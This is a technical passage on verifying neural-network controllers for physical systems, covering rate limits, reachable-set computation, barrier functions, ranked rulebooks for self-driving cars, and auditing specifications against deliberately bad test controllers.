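For a rate limit, let *p* be the previous action and *f* the physical model, and assume that the controller observes the whole state *s*. The enlarged state is (*s*, *p*), and in one step it becomes

(*f*(*s*, π(*s*)), π(*s*)).

The rate limit holds if the system never enters a state with |π(*s*) − *p*| > *r*. This condition has the same form as never leaving the lane, so a program that can prove either property can in principle prove the other.

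The starting states must now include a previous action. If the cart stands at 1 m with a previous command of 0, its first command of −5 m/s violates the limit of 4 before the cart has moved. The same can happen when a driver hands over to an automated system. The extra state variables also make the proof harder. A car with steering and braking needs two of them for a rate limit and ten for the half-second limit.

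### Pushing a set of states through the loop

The most direct way to verify a closed loop is to compute its reachable set, which contains every state the loop can enter from the starting states. A program starts with a box of states and bounds the network's output over that box, using the methods for a single network. It then applies the physical model to the box and the range of outputs to get a box for the next step, and repeats. If none of the boxes contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe for that many steps.

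Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that for sufficiently general systems, no algorithm can always decide exactly which states are reachable. Programs therefore compute boxes that are guaranteed to contain every reachable state but may also contain unreachable ones.

Suppose the original cart starts between 0.8 and 1.2 m. With *u* = −5*x*, its command is between −6 and −4 m/s. The simplest method combines the extremes of the two ranges, which puts the next position between 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 m and 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 m. The cart actually halves its distance wherever it starts, so the true range is 0.4 to 0.6 m. The 0.2 m bound combines the position of a cart at 0.8 m with the command for a cart at 1.2 m.

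In the next step, the program starts from positions between 0.2 and 0.8 m, so it allows commands between −4 and −1 m/s. The lowest position is then 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 m and the highest is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 m. The table continues the calculation for one more step and also shows the change in command, which the program computes by subtracting one range from the other.

| Step | True position (m) | Computed position (m) | True change in command (m/s) | Computed change in command (m/s) |
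|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 2 to 3 | 0 to 5 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.7 | 1 to 1.5 | −2.5 to 5 |
| 3 | 0.1 to 0.15 | −0.55 to 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.75 | −5 to 6.25 |

The real cart approaches its goal without overshooting, and its command changes less with each step. The computed ranges also allow the cart to overshoot and its command to swing back and forth by more with each step, so the program can't prove the limit of 4 m/s, which the cart never comes close to violating after its first command. The computed range of positions grows by half at every step. After ten steps it is 23 m wide, while the true range is 0.4 mm wide.

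This also happens with real verification programs. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) tested a program that passes plain intervals through a model of a quadrotor for ten steps. Its ranges became infinite in up to 95% of cases because the numbers grew too large for the computer to represent.

### Keeping track of what depends on what

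The ranges grow because the program forgets that the command depends on the position. We can avoid this by writing both in terms of the same unknown. Let the starting position be 1 + 0.2*z*, where *z* is between −1 and 1. The command is then −5 − *z*, and the next position is

1 + 0.2*z* + 0.1(−5 − *z*) = 0.5 + 0.1*z*,

which gives exactly 0.4 to 0.6 m. The next command is −2.5 − 0.5*z*, so the change in command is 2.5 + 0.5*z*, or 2 to 3 m/s, as it should be.

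A neural network isn't exactly linear, so the program encloses its output between two parallel linear functions and carries the gap forward as an error. Suppose this adds an error of up to 0.2 m/s to the cart's command at every step. If the program treats the errors as plain intervals, the position is uncertain by 2 cm after one step, 5 cm after two and 2.3 m after ten. The uncertainty starts growing later but grows just as fast.

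Shen and Chou's program works this way, representing each set of states by a Taylor model, a polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error. It mostly uses linear polynomials so that a graphics processor can handle many sets at once. It keeps the linear form throughout, whereas earlier programs of this type typically turned the set into a plain box before bounding the network, which discards the dependence. The program also adds the current command to the state, but only to hold it constant until the next decision. Proving a rate limit would require keeping the previous command as well.

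Shen and Chou's largest test is a simulated swarm of six quadrotors with 72 state variables. Their program computed ranges for 100 steps, or two seconds of flight, in 0.20 seconds. The computed position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 sampled flights. Their description of the test doesn't mention a neural controller.

For a single quadrotor with a neural controller, the median volume of the computed set was 1.9 times that of the sampled set at the normal horizon, and 18.6 times when the horizon was five times as long. The second median excludes the 42% of cases in which the computed set became infinite. Splitting the starting set into eight parts reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite results to 24%. These ratios exaggerate the error in each direction, because volume multiplies the widths in all directions. If the volume covers all 12 state variables,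 a ratio of 18.6 corresponds to ranges about 28% too wide in each. The infinite results are a more serious problem, because nothing can be proved from them.

Splitting doesn't always help this much. For a simulated arm with ten joints and 40 state variables, the computed range of the hand's position over 100 steps was 0.84 by 1.23, while sampling gave 0.48 by 0.63. Splitting into 512 parts reduced the computed range only to 0.74 by 0.90.

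A failed proof can therefore mean that the controller is unsafe or that the boxes are too large. Kresse and colleagues trained a controller for a simulated car that must drive past two obstacles. It had no failures in 1,000 sampled runs, yet their program found a possible collision after three steps. The program then changed the controller's action in 39 small regions of the state space, and the proof succeeded. This took 42 seconds. The sampled runs almost never entered some of these regions, and Kresse and colleagues don't know whether those regions contained rare failures or none.

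### Proofs without a time limit

A reachable set for two seconds of flight doesn't cover the third second. Kresse and colleagues' program can sometimes remove the time limit. If all the boxes at one step lie inside the boxes of the step before, the system can never reach any new states, so the result holds forever.

Their controllers make this easier because each one divides the state space into cells and always takes the same action within a cell. The program can therefore use the exact action instead of bounding a network's output. For a cruise-control task with two state variables, distance and relative speed, it repaired controllers and verified them for unlimited time in 2 to 19 seconds on average, depending on how much information it was given about states from which failure was already unavoidable. For a spacecraft docking task, verification took over 850 steps and between 15 and 65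 minutes.

But such a controller's action can jump whenever the state crosses from one cell to the next. The repairs can add to these jumps. In some of the cruise-control tests, full braking was the only repair available, so a car that crosses into a repaired cell may go from no braking to full braking in one step. The proof that the car won't hit the one in front is still valid, but the controller might now break a rate limit that it met before the repair.

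*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) avoids verifying the system step by step. Engineers first prove that a control envelope, a rule that determines which actions are permitted in each state, is safe for unlimited time. They do this in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for proving statements about programs that control physical systems. They then check that the network always chooses a permitted action. This check involves only the network, so no error can build up over time.

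For example, let a car approach a stationary obstacle at distance *D* with speed *v*, and let *B* be its full braking and *T* the time between decisions. An acceleration *a* is safe for the next *T* seconds if the car can still stop afterwards:

*D* − *vT* − *aT*²/2 ≥ (*v* + *aT*)² / (2*B*).

At 10 m/s, with *B* = 5 m/s² and *T* = 0.1 s, the car may coast at 12 m from the obstacle, because coasting for 0.1 s leaves 11 m and it needs 10 m to stop. At 10.5 m it must brake. The formula contains squares, which most network verifiers can't handle, so Teuber and colleagues replace it with linear approximations and check any apparent violation against the exact formula.

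They applied the method to networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They examined eight cases in level flight, each with a different previous advisory. Two were proved safe, in about 20 minutes each. The other six each contained between 5,259 and 49,428 regions with unsafe advice. In one of these cases, the network advised a descent after advising a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute, and the two aircraft nearly collided six seconds later. The largest networks Teuber and colleagues had verified contained 270 ReLUs.

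A stability proof is another way to cover unlimited time. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial from May 2026, explain how to obtain one with the program that won the 2025 verification competition. The engineer supplies a Lyapunov function *V*, which is zero at the goal, positive elsewhere, and must fall at every step, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. If *g*(*x*) is the state that follows *x*, the program checks for every *x* in a box that either

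*V*(*x*) ≥ ρ, or *g*(*x*) is in the box and *V*(*g*(*x*)) ≤ (1 − κ)*V*(*x*),

where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The states in the box with *V* below ρ then form a set that the system never leaves, and from which it approaches the goal. For the cart with *u* = −5*x*, *V* can be *x*², because halving *x* reduces *x*² to a quarter.

### What has been proved so far

None of these four works proves a rate or jerk limit. The table lists the main results. The tutorial is not in the table because it explains methods on examples with one or two state variables and reports no run times for them.

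| System | State variables | Time covered | Run time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six quadrotors | 72 | 2 s (100 steps) | 0.20 s | enclosure of the reachable states |
| Ten-joint arm | 40 | 1 s (100 steps) | 0.05 to 0.39 s | enclosure of the reachable states |
| Cruise control | 2 | unlimited | 2 to 19 s, with repair | no collision |
| Docking spacecraft | 4 | until docked (over 850 steps) | 15 to 65 min, with repair | unsafe states avoided |
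| Aircraft advisories, level flight | 3 | unlimited | about 20 min per proof | no collision in two of eight cases |

Avoiding a set of states doesn't imply smooth control. When the approaching car is far from the obstacle, the envelope permits both coasting and full braking, so a controller that alternates between them at every step passes the check. Stability doesn't imply smooth control either. With *u* = −10*x*, the cart reaches its goal from 1 m in a single step, which is as stable as a controller can be, but its command jumps from −10 to 0 m/s.

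Li and colleagues also describe a contraction proof, which shows that two runs move closer together at every step. Contraction is a relational property, like a Lipschitz bound. The cart that reaches its goal in one step is also contracting, since any two runs meet after that step.

The same tools could probably prove rate limits for small systems. Once a Lyapunov function has established a set that the system never leaves, the program would only need to check one more condition in that set:

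|π(*g*(*x*)) − π(*x*)| ≤ *r*.

For the cart with *u* = −5*x*, the left side is 2.5|*x*|, so a cart that starts within 1 m of its goal never changes its command by more than 2.5 m/s after the first command. For a neural controller, the program would have to bound a calculation that contains the network twice, with the physical model in between. The tutorial's program accepts such calculations, but how large a network it could handle is an open question, since two copies of a network are much harder to verify than one.

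### Enforcing the limit after the network

Proving a rate limit is unnecessary if a rate limiter enforces it. If *n* is the network's output and *p* the previous command, the limiter sends

*a* = max(*p* − *r*, min(*p* + *r*, *n*)).

This is within *r* of *p* for any network, any observation and any physical system. The limit holds by construction.

A limiter can always satisfy a rate limit by repeating the previous command, but a limit on second differences can leave it with no permitted command. Suppose the steering is at 18 degrees after rising by 5 degrees in the last step, the second difference is limited to 1 degree, and the wheels can't turn beyond 20 degrees. The next step must raise the steering by at least 4 degrees, which would take it to 22. Slowing from 5 degrees per step to a stop takes another 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 degrees, so the limiter has to look ahead and start slowing the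 steering no later than when it reaches 10 degrees.

The designer still has to prove that the system is safe with the limiter, because an earlier proof for the network without one doesn't carry over. A limiter can destabilise a system that was stable without it, as the example of the diverging vehicle in the discussion of rate limiters showed. The envelope for the approaching car also assumes that full braking is available at once, which is no longer true with a limiter.

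This proof must also include the previous command. The car from the stopping example, at 15 m/s with full braking of 7 m/s² and a jerk cap of 5 m/s³, needs 16.1 m to stop if it is already braking fully and 26.0 m if it hasn't begun to brake. With an obstacle 20 m ahead, the same position and speed are safe in the first case and unsafe in the second. A proof that tracks only distance and speed must treat both cases as unsafe, and so require the car to keep a much larger distance from the obstacle.

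The limiter adds little difficulty. It consists of a maximum and a minimum, which the program in the tutorial supports, so an engineer can verify the network, the limiter and the physical model as one calculation.

### When the physical model is wrong

A closed-loop proof depends entirely on the model. The cruise-control proofs of Kresse and colleagues and the cruise-control envelope that Teuber and colleagues use as their main example both assume that the car in front keeps a constant speed. If the car in front brakes as hard as the car behind can, full braking no longer reduces the difference in speed, and a gap that is safe in the model may be too short.

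Engineers can allow for such errors by verifying a range of models. Suppose the cart moves by between 0.08*u* and 0.12*u* per step instead of exactly 0.1*u*. From anywhere within 1 m, it still moves closer to its goal at every step, and its command changes by at most 3 m/s instead of 2.5. The proof then covers every cart in the range, though the limit is slightly looser. A wider range can also expose failures that tests miss. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer a simulated airship in the wind. It performed very well on average, but when they allowed for every possible gust within a limit, they found it unsafe in large parts of its input space.

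Often the model is itself a neural network trained on recordings of the machine. Shen and Chou note that their guarantees then apply to the learned model, and suggest adding a margin for its errors, for example with conformal prediction, which sets the margin from the model's errors on separate data. This margin holds only with a certain probability. If it covers 95% of individual steps and the errors are independent, a 100-step run stays entirely within it only 0.6% of the time, so the margin should cover whole runs instead. Shen and Chou also describe systems that make and break contact with objects as a remaining challenge. This is a serious gap for jerk limits, because a robot's motion is often most abrupt when it touches something.

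A rate limiter keeps the command within its limit even if the model is wrong, but it may make the effects of the model's error worse. Suppose the cart with *u* = −5*x* starts at 1 m with its command already at −5 m/s, and a limiter lets the command change by at most 2.5 m/s per step. In the model, the command never needs to change faster than this, and the cart never passes its goal. If the real cart moves three times as far for each command, it overshoots by 0.5 m without the limiter. With the limiter, it overshoots by 1.25 m because the command can't reverse quickly enough.

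## What must be added to a smoothness specification, and what new gaps does that open?

A rate limiter can keep every command within its limit while the machine overshoots, because a smoothness limit doesn't refer to where the machine is. A useful specification needs more clauses, and each one opens a new gap. For example, suppose a car drives at 20 m/s, updates its commands every tenth of a second and can brake at up to 8 m/s², in a lane that leaves 0.85 m to spare on each side. At first, its specification contains only a rate limit, which lets braking change by at most 1 m/s² per step and the target position across the lane by at most 5 cm per step. This excludes jolts, but a car could still meet the specification while driving into a wall without braking.

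### Where the car may be

The most obvious addition is a safety invariant, a set of acceptable states that the car must never leave. The car takes *v*²/16 metres to stop under full braking, so the new clause requires its distance *D* from any obstacle ahead to be at least *v*²/16 at every step. The car heading for the wall breaks this clause as soon as it is less than 25 m away.

Engineers often enforce such a clause with a control barrier function, a function *h* of the state that is zero or positive exactly when the state is acceptable. Here *h* = *D* − *v*²/16. Checking the sign of *h* isn't enough, because a car with *h* just above zero and its brakes off is about to break the clause. The barrier condition therefore limits how fast *h* may fall:

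*h*′ ≥ −α*h*,

where the designer chooses the positive number α. The smaller *h* is, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. If the car brakes at *b*, then *h*′ = −*v* + *vb*/8, and the condition becomes

*b* ≥ 8(1 − α*h*/*v*).

A safety filter keeps the network's command if it meets this condition and otherwise replaces it with the nearest command that does. With α = 1 per second, a car travelling at 20 m/s doesn't have to brake while it is more than 45 m from the obstacle. If it is still travelling at 20 m/s, it must brake at 4 m/s² when it is 35 m away and fully when it is 25 m away.

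A car that sees the obstacle from far away and brakes no harder than the condition requires will increase its braking at a rate of at most 8α m/s³. This bound is within the rate limit of 10 m/s³ when α = 1, but not when α = 2. A smaller α makes the car brake earlier and more gently, an effect that *Auxiliary-Variable Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2025) also describes in a simplified cruise-control problem.

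The stopping-distance clause covers only what lies ahead. On an empty road, a car with reversed steering or a slow sideways drift still passes, so the specification also needs a lane clause requiring the car to stay within 0.85 m of the centre. More generally, Choi (2025) shows in *When are safety filters safe?* that a filter can satisfy its barrier condition while other parts of the state grow without limit. The earlier cart, which kept its pole almost upright while racing off along the track, would likewise pass a clause about the pole's angle.

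### When no command satisfies both clauses

The stopping-distance clause assumes immediate full braking, which the rate limit forbids. The table shows how much distance the car needs to stop if its braking can rise by only 1 m/s² per step.

| Speed | Already braking at 8 m/s² | Already braking at 4 m/s² | Not yet braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6.3 m | 7.0 m | 9.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 25.0 m | 26.5 m | 31.8 m |
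| 30 m/s | 56.3 m | 58.5 m | 66.5 m |

Suppose a child steps out 28 m ahead of the car while it is travelling at 20 m/s with its brakes off. The car can satisfy either the rate limit or the stopping-distance clause, but no sequence of commands satisfies both. It can satisfy both exactly when *D* is at least the figure in the table. Fewer states meet this condition than would allow the car to satisfy the stopping-distance clause alone.

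*Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) gives an exact test of whether a permitted command exists at the current step. The test computes the range each actuator can reach in one step, given its position limit, its rate limit and the previous command. It then adds up the most that each actuator can contribute towards the barrier condition. If the total is less than the condition requires, no permitted command can satisfy it. The car has only one actuator, and the most it can reach is the previous braking plus 1 m/s².

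The test can fail even when the car is safe. At 35 m and 20 m/s with the brakes off, the barrier condition with α = 1 requires 4 m/s² and the car can reach only 1, yet it could stop smoothly in 31.8 m. The test can also succeed when the car can no longer stop in time. With α = 5, it succeeds for a car 30 m from the obstacle without requiring any braking. Even if the car brakes as hard as the rate limit allows from then on, two steps later the condition requires 4.4 m/s² and the car can reach only 3. Autenrieb and colleagues acknowledge that satisfying the condition now doesn't establish that the system can satisfy it later.

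A better barrier uses the distances in the table instead of *v*²/16. *High Relative Degree Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (2021) builds such barriers by choosing a control law in advance and calculating how close the system would come to a violation if it followed that law from now on. For the car, the law could be "increase braking by 1 m/s² per step until you stop". From any state where following this law avoids a violation, some permitted command always exists.

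But the child can still put the car outside this set by stepping out 28 m ahead. To rule that out, the car must drive slowly enough to stop within 28 m wherever people might appear at that distance. The rate limit reduces the maximum speed at which it can do so from 76 km/h to 67 km/h.

*Integral Control Barrier Functions for Dynamically Defined Control Laws* (2020) instead treats the command as part of the state. The filter then chooses how fast the command changes, and limits on the command become barriers like any other. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) proves that two such barriers can conflict even when each is satisfiable alone, but only where they push the command in exactly opposite directions. A safe distance and a limit on braking push in opposite directions whenever the car has to brake hard.

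Kiss and colleagues simulated a car that follows a slower one, with a delay of 1.2 seconds between command and effect. A filter that ignored the delay broke both the distance limit and the acceleration limit, while one that predicted the car's state 1.2 seconds ahead kept both. When the predicting filter assumed only half the true delay, it needed an extra margin to keep the distance limit. The simulation limited the size of the commanded acceleration but not its rate of change, so it doesn't settle the harder case of a rate limit.

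Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Guaranteed Lipschitz Continuity via Filtered Control Barrier Functions*, do limit the rate. For a command *u* between *u*min and *u*max, they require

−κ(*u* − *u*min) ≤ *u*′ ≤ κ(*u*max − *u*).

If κ is 1.25 per second, the car's braking can increase at up to 10 m/s³ from zero, but at only 5 m/s³ once it reaches 4 m/s², and it never quite reaches 8 m/s². Stopping from 20 m/s then takes 38.5 m, compared with 31.8 m under the plain rate limit. The guarantee of safety and bounded rate also assumes that some command always satisfies every condition at once, which is the point in doubt.

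Liu and colleagues compared their method with a filter that only penalised changes in the command. The simulated vehicle had to steer round an obstacle. The filter succeeded from a starting heading of 30 degrees, but from 15 degrees it ran out of permitted commands partway through. A penalty can't forbid any command, so the penalty must have led the vehicle into a state where the hard constraints ruled out every command.

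Some designs resolve the conflict implicitly. In one of the filters that *The Space-Time Transform* (2026) compares, the command is a jerk. The formula first raises the command to whatever the barrier requires and then caps it at the maximum jerk, so the jerk limit takes priority whenever the two conflict.

### Smooth unless there is an emergency

An exception that suspends the rate limit in an emergency can make the clauses compatible again. Under the UN definition, an emergency begins when avoiding a collision requires braking of at least 5 m/s². At 20 m/s, that happens when an obstacle is within 40 m. This is early enough, because the car can still stop smoothly from 31.8 m. For the child at 28 m, the limit no longer applies, and the car can stop with 3 m to spare.

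Both safety and smoothness now depend on the emergency detector. If it misses the child, the limit stays on, and the car hits the child at 28 km/h even if it brakes as hard as the limit allows. If it reports an emergency on an empty road, the car may go from no braking to 8 m/s² in one step. At a rate of one false alarm per million steps, one car would have a false alarm about once in 28 hours of driving, and a fleet of 1,000 cars about once every 100 seconds. Waiting for three detections in a row would remove many false alarms, but the car would travel another 4 m in the meantime. Some false alarms would also remain, because a shadow that looks like a child in one camera image often still does in the next two.

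The specification must also state whether "emergency" means a real emergency or one reported by the car's sensors. If reported emergencies count, a car that brakes hard for an obstacle its sensors falsely report still satisfies the specification. If only real ones count, this phantom braking is a violation, but a car with imperfect sensors can't be guaranteed to comply. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, describes a framework that models exceptions explicitly, so that a monitor can determine whether an exception justified breaking a rule. To catch phantom braking, such a monitor would need to count only real emergencies and use evidence from after the event.

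An exception for emergencies also covers emergencies that the car causes itself. A controller could coast towards every stationary queue until it is 40 m away, brake at 8 m/s² and still meet the specification. To exclude this, the exception should apply only if the car could not have stopped smoothly after the obstacle came into view. The controller then needs a long enough planning horizon. A smooth stop from 20 m/s takes about 2.9 seconds, so a planner with a two-second horizon will detect some obstacles too late. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar failure, in which a planner obeys the rules until the car is so close to a traffic sign that it cannot avoid a violation.

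### Rank the rules instead

A designer can rank the rules instead of listing exceptions. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) introduced this approach for the self-driving cars of their employer, nuTonomy, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. A rule assigns each possible outcome a number for how badly the outcome breaks it, with 0 for full compliance. A rulebook is a set of rules with a priority order. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* breaks more badly than *y*, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* breaks less badly.

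Suppose the collision rule measures impact speed and ranks above an abruptness rule, which measures how far the largest change in braking exceeds 1 m/s². For the child at 28 m, full braking at once scores 0 m/s for collision and 7 m/s² for abruptness, while braking within the rate limit scores 7.8 m/s and 0 m/s². Full braking is better because the collision rule ranks higher, so the specification doesn't need to define an emergency.

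Ranking also removes the problem of incompatible clauses, because there is always a least bad outcome. This works only if every limit is in the rulebook. In one experiment, Censi and colleagues capped the car's braking at 3.5 m/s² and made two vehicles appear about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, while the car was travelling at 9.5 m/s. A collision was unavoidable under that cap, and the rulebook could only determine which vehicle the car hit. At 7 m/s² the car could have stopped in 6.4 m. They set the cap to create the dilemma, but a comfort limit outside the rulebook would have the same effect, since it would outrank even the collision rule.

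The choice between the two vehicles depended on the ranking. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down. When collisions for which the car was at fault ranked above those that others caused, it stayed in its lane. A mathematical order can't show which ranking is right. Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top of their illustrative hierarchy and comfort and progress at the bottom, but they consider only the first of these placements settled and call the other priorities "open for discussion". They estimate that a complete set for Massachusetts or Singapore would have about 200 rules in about a dozen ranked groups. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, treats its rankings only as baselines because different situations call for different ones, and proposes adjusting them to match people's judgements of recorded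 drives.

A strict ranking also gives lower rules no weight until the higher ones tie. The collision rule scores stopping 3 m from the child the same as stopping just short of the child. Raising the braking by 2 m/s² per step is less abrupt than full braking at once, and it stops the car in 27.95 m, so the rulebook ranks it higher even though the car stops only 5 cm from the child. A clearance rule fixes this, but if it rewarded every extra centimetre, it would justify any amount of jolting to gain one more. Censi and colleagues' clearance rule counts only the shortfall below a minimum, which somebody still has to choose.

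Uncertainty makes this worse. If the collision rule measures expected impact speed, even a one-in-a-million chance that a shadow is a child outranks the certainty of a jolt, so the car would brake hard for shadows. The top-ranked rule should therefore also count the harm that hard braking can do. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends rulebooks to uncertain outcomes. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) explains that a conventional weighted sum corresponds to giving all the rules equal rank. A weighted sum would let a large jolt outweigh a tiny risk, but the designer would have to state how much risk is worth accepting to avoid a given jolt.

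### Progress

The specification must also require progress, because a parked car satisfies every clause so far, as does a car that brakes fully to a stop and stays there. Manganaris and colleagues distinguish safety clauses, which must hold at every moment, from guarantee clauses, which must come true at least once, and recurrence clauses, which must come true again and again. "The car eventually reaches its destination" is a guarantee clause, but no finite recording can violate it, because the car could still arrive after the recording ends. A testable progress clause needs a deadline, such as "whenever the road ahead has been clear for ten seconds, the car must have covered at least 20 m in that time."

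This clause excludes the parked car but permits one that crawls along a motorway at 2 m/s. It can also require dangerous behaviour: if the road beyond a red light is empty, it counts as clear, so after ten seconds the car must drive through the light. The definition of "clear" must therefore include permission to go, which the car must also be able to detect.

Progress can also conflict with the lane clause, as when a broken-down lorry blocks the lane. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) notes that "reach the goal" can be a rule like any other in a rulebook. Censi and colleagues rank getting past a blockage above both lane keeping and clearance. The car should therefore pass, but that ranking doesn't determine whether it should cross the lane line or stay in its lane and pass close to the lorry. In their experiment, the car crossed the line when clearance ranked above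 lane keeping and stayed in its lane when the order was reversed.

If a strict ranking puts progress last, however, progress may never count. Any trip carries some risk of a collision, so a car that minimises expected harm before all else would never set out. The collision rule has to exclude risks below some threshold, and choosing that threshold is again a matter of judgement.

### An audit with bad controllers

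A designer can find many of these gaps before building anything by checking the specification against controllers known to be bad and one abrupt manoeuvre known to be right. The table shows these checks for the car. Each column up to "progress" adds a clause to the column before it, and italics mark wrong verdicts. The simulator supplies true positions, but the exception and the progress clause use the car's sensor readings.

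| Test run | Rate limit | + stopping distance | + lane | + emergency exception | + progress | Ranked rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: never brakes for a wall | *passes* | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Sign-flipped: steers away from the centre, at most 5 cm per step | *passes* | *passes* | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Drifting: moves 2 cm sideways per step | *passes* | *passes* | fails | fails | fails | fails |
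| Delayed: begins a smooth stop when a reading 0.5 s old shows 35 m | *passes* | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Inactive: stays parked on a clear road | *passes* | *passes* | *passes* | *passes* | fails | fails |
| Phantom: brakes from 0 to 8 m/s² for a false reading | fails | fails | fails | *passes* | *passes* | fails |
| Necessary stop: brakes from 0 to 8 m/s² for the child at 28 m | *fails* | *fails* | *fails* | passes | passes | passes |

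A ranking has no pass mark, so the last column compares each run with another run. The bad controllers are compared with a careful driver, and the necessary stop is compared with braking within the rate limit. The rules give collision the highest priority, followed by lane keeping, abruptness and travel time. This column has no wrong verdicts partly because outcomes are judged after the event, when the phantom is known not to be real, whereas the controller has to choose without knowing that.

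The table also shows what each clause contributes. The emergency exception corrects the verdict on the necessary stop but makes the verdict on the phantom wrong. If a new column is identical to the one before it, the new clause changes no verdicts on these tests, so either the clause is redundant or the tests are missing a case.

### Clauses that do nothing, and clauses that conflict

Some clauses are true of every run. A limit of 8 m/s² per step can't exclude anything if braking always lies between 0 and 8. A conditional clause is also trivially true when its condition never holds, and an exception can suspend a clause almost all the time. If an emergency were defined as a required deceleration of at least 0.5 m/s² instead of 5, then at 20 m/s any stationary object within 400 m would suspend the rate limit. Counting the steps in ordinary driving at which each clause applies helps expose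 these problems, as does deleting each clause in turn to see whether any verdict changes.

If the necessary stop fails the specification, the designer should check for a conflict by searching for any run from the same starting state that passes. When the rate limit and the stopping distance both apply, no run starting between 25 and 31.8 m passes. A verifier would still prove that every compliant run from there avoids the child, because there are no compliant runs. The search should cover whole runs, since a permitted command at the next step may lead to a state where no command is permitted. It should also distinguish a proven conflict from a case the solver failed to resolve. Autenrieb and colleagues' method does this for a single step by returning a verified command, a proof that none exists, or "unresolved" when rounding errors leave the case too close to decide.
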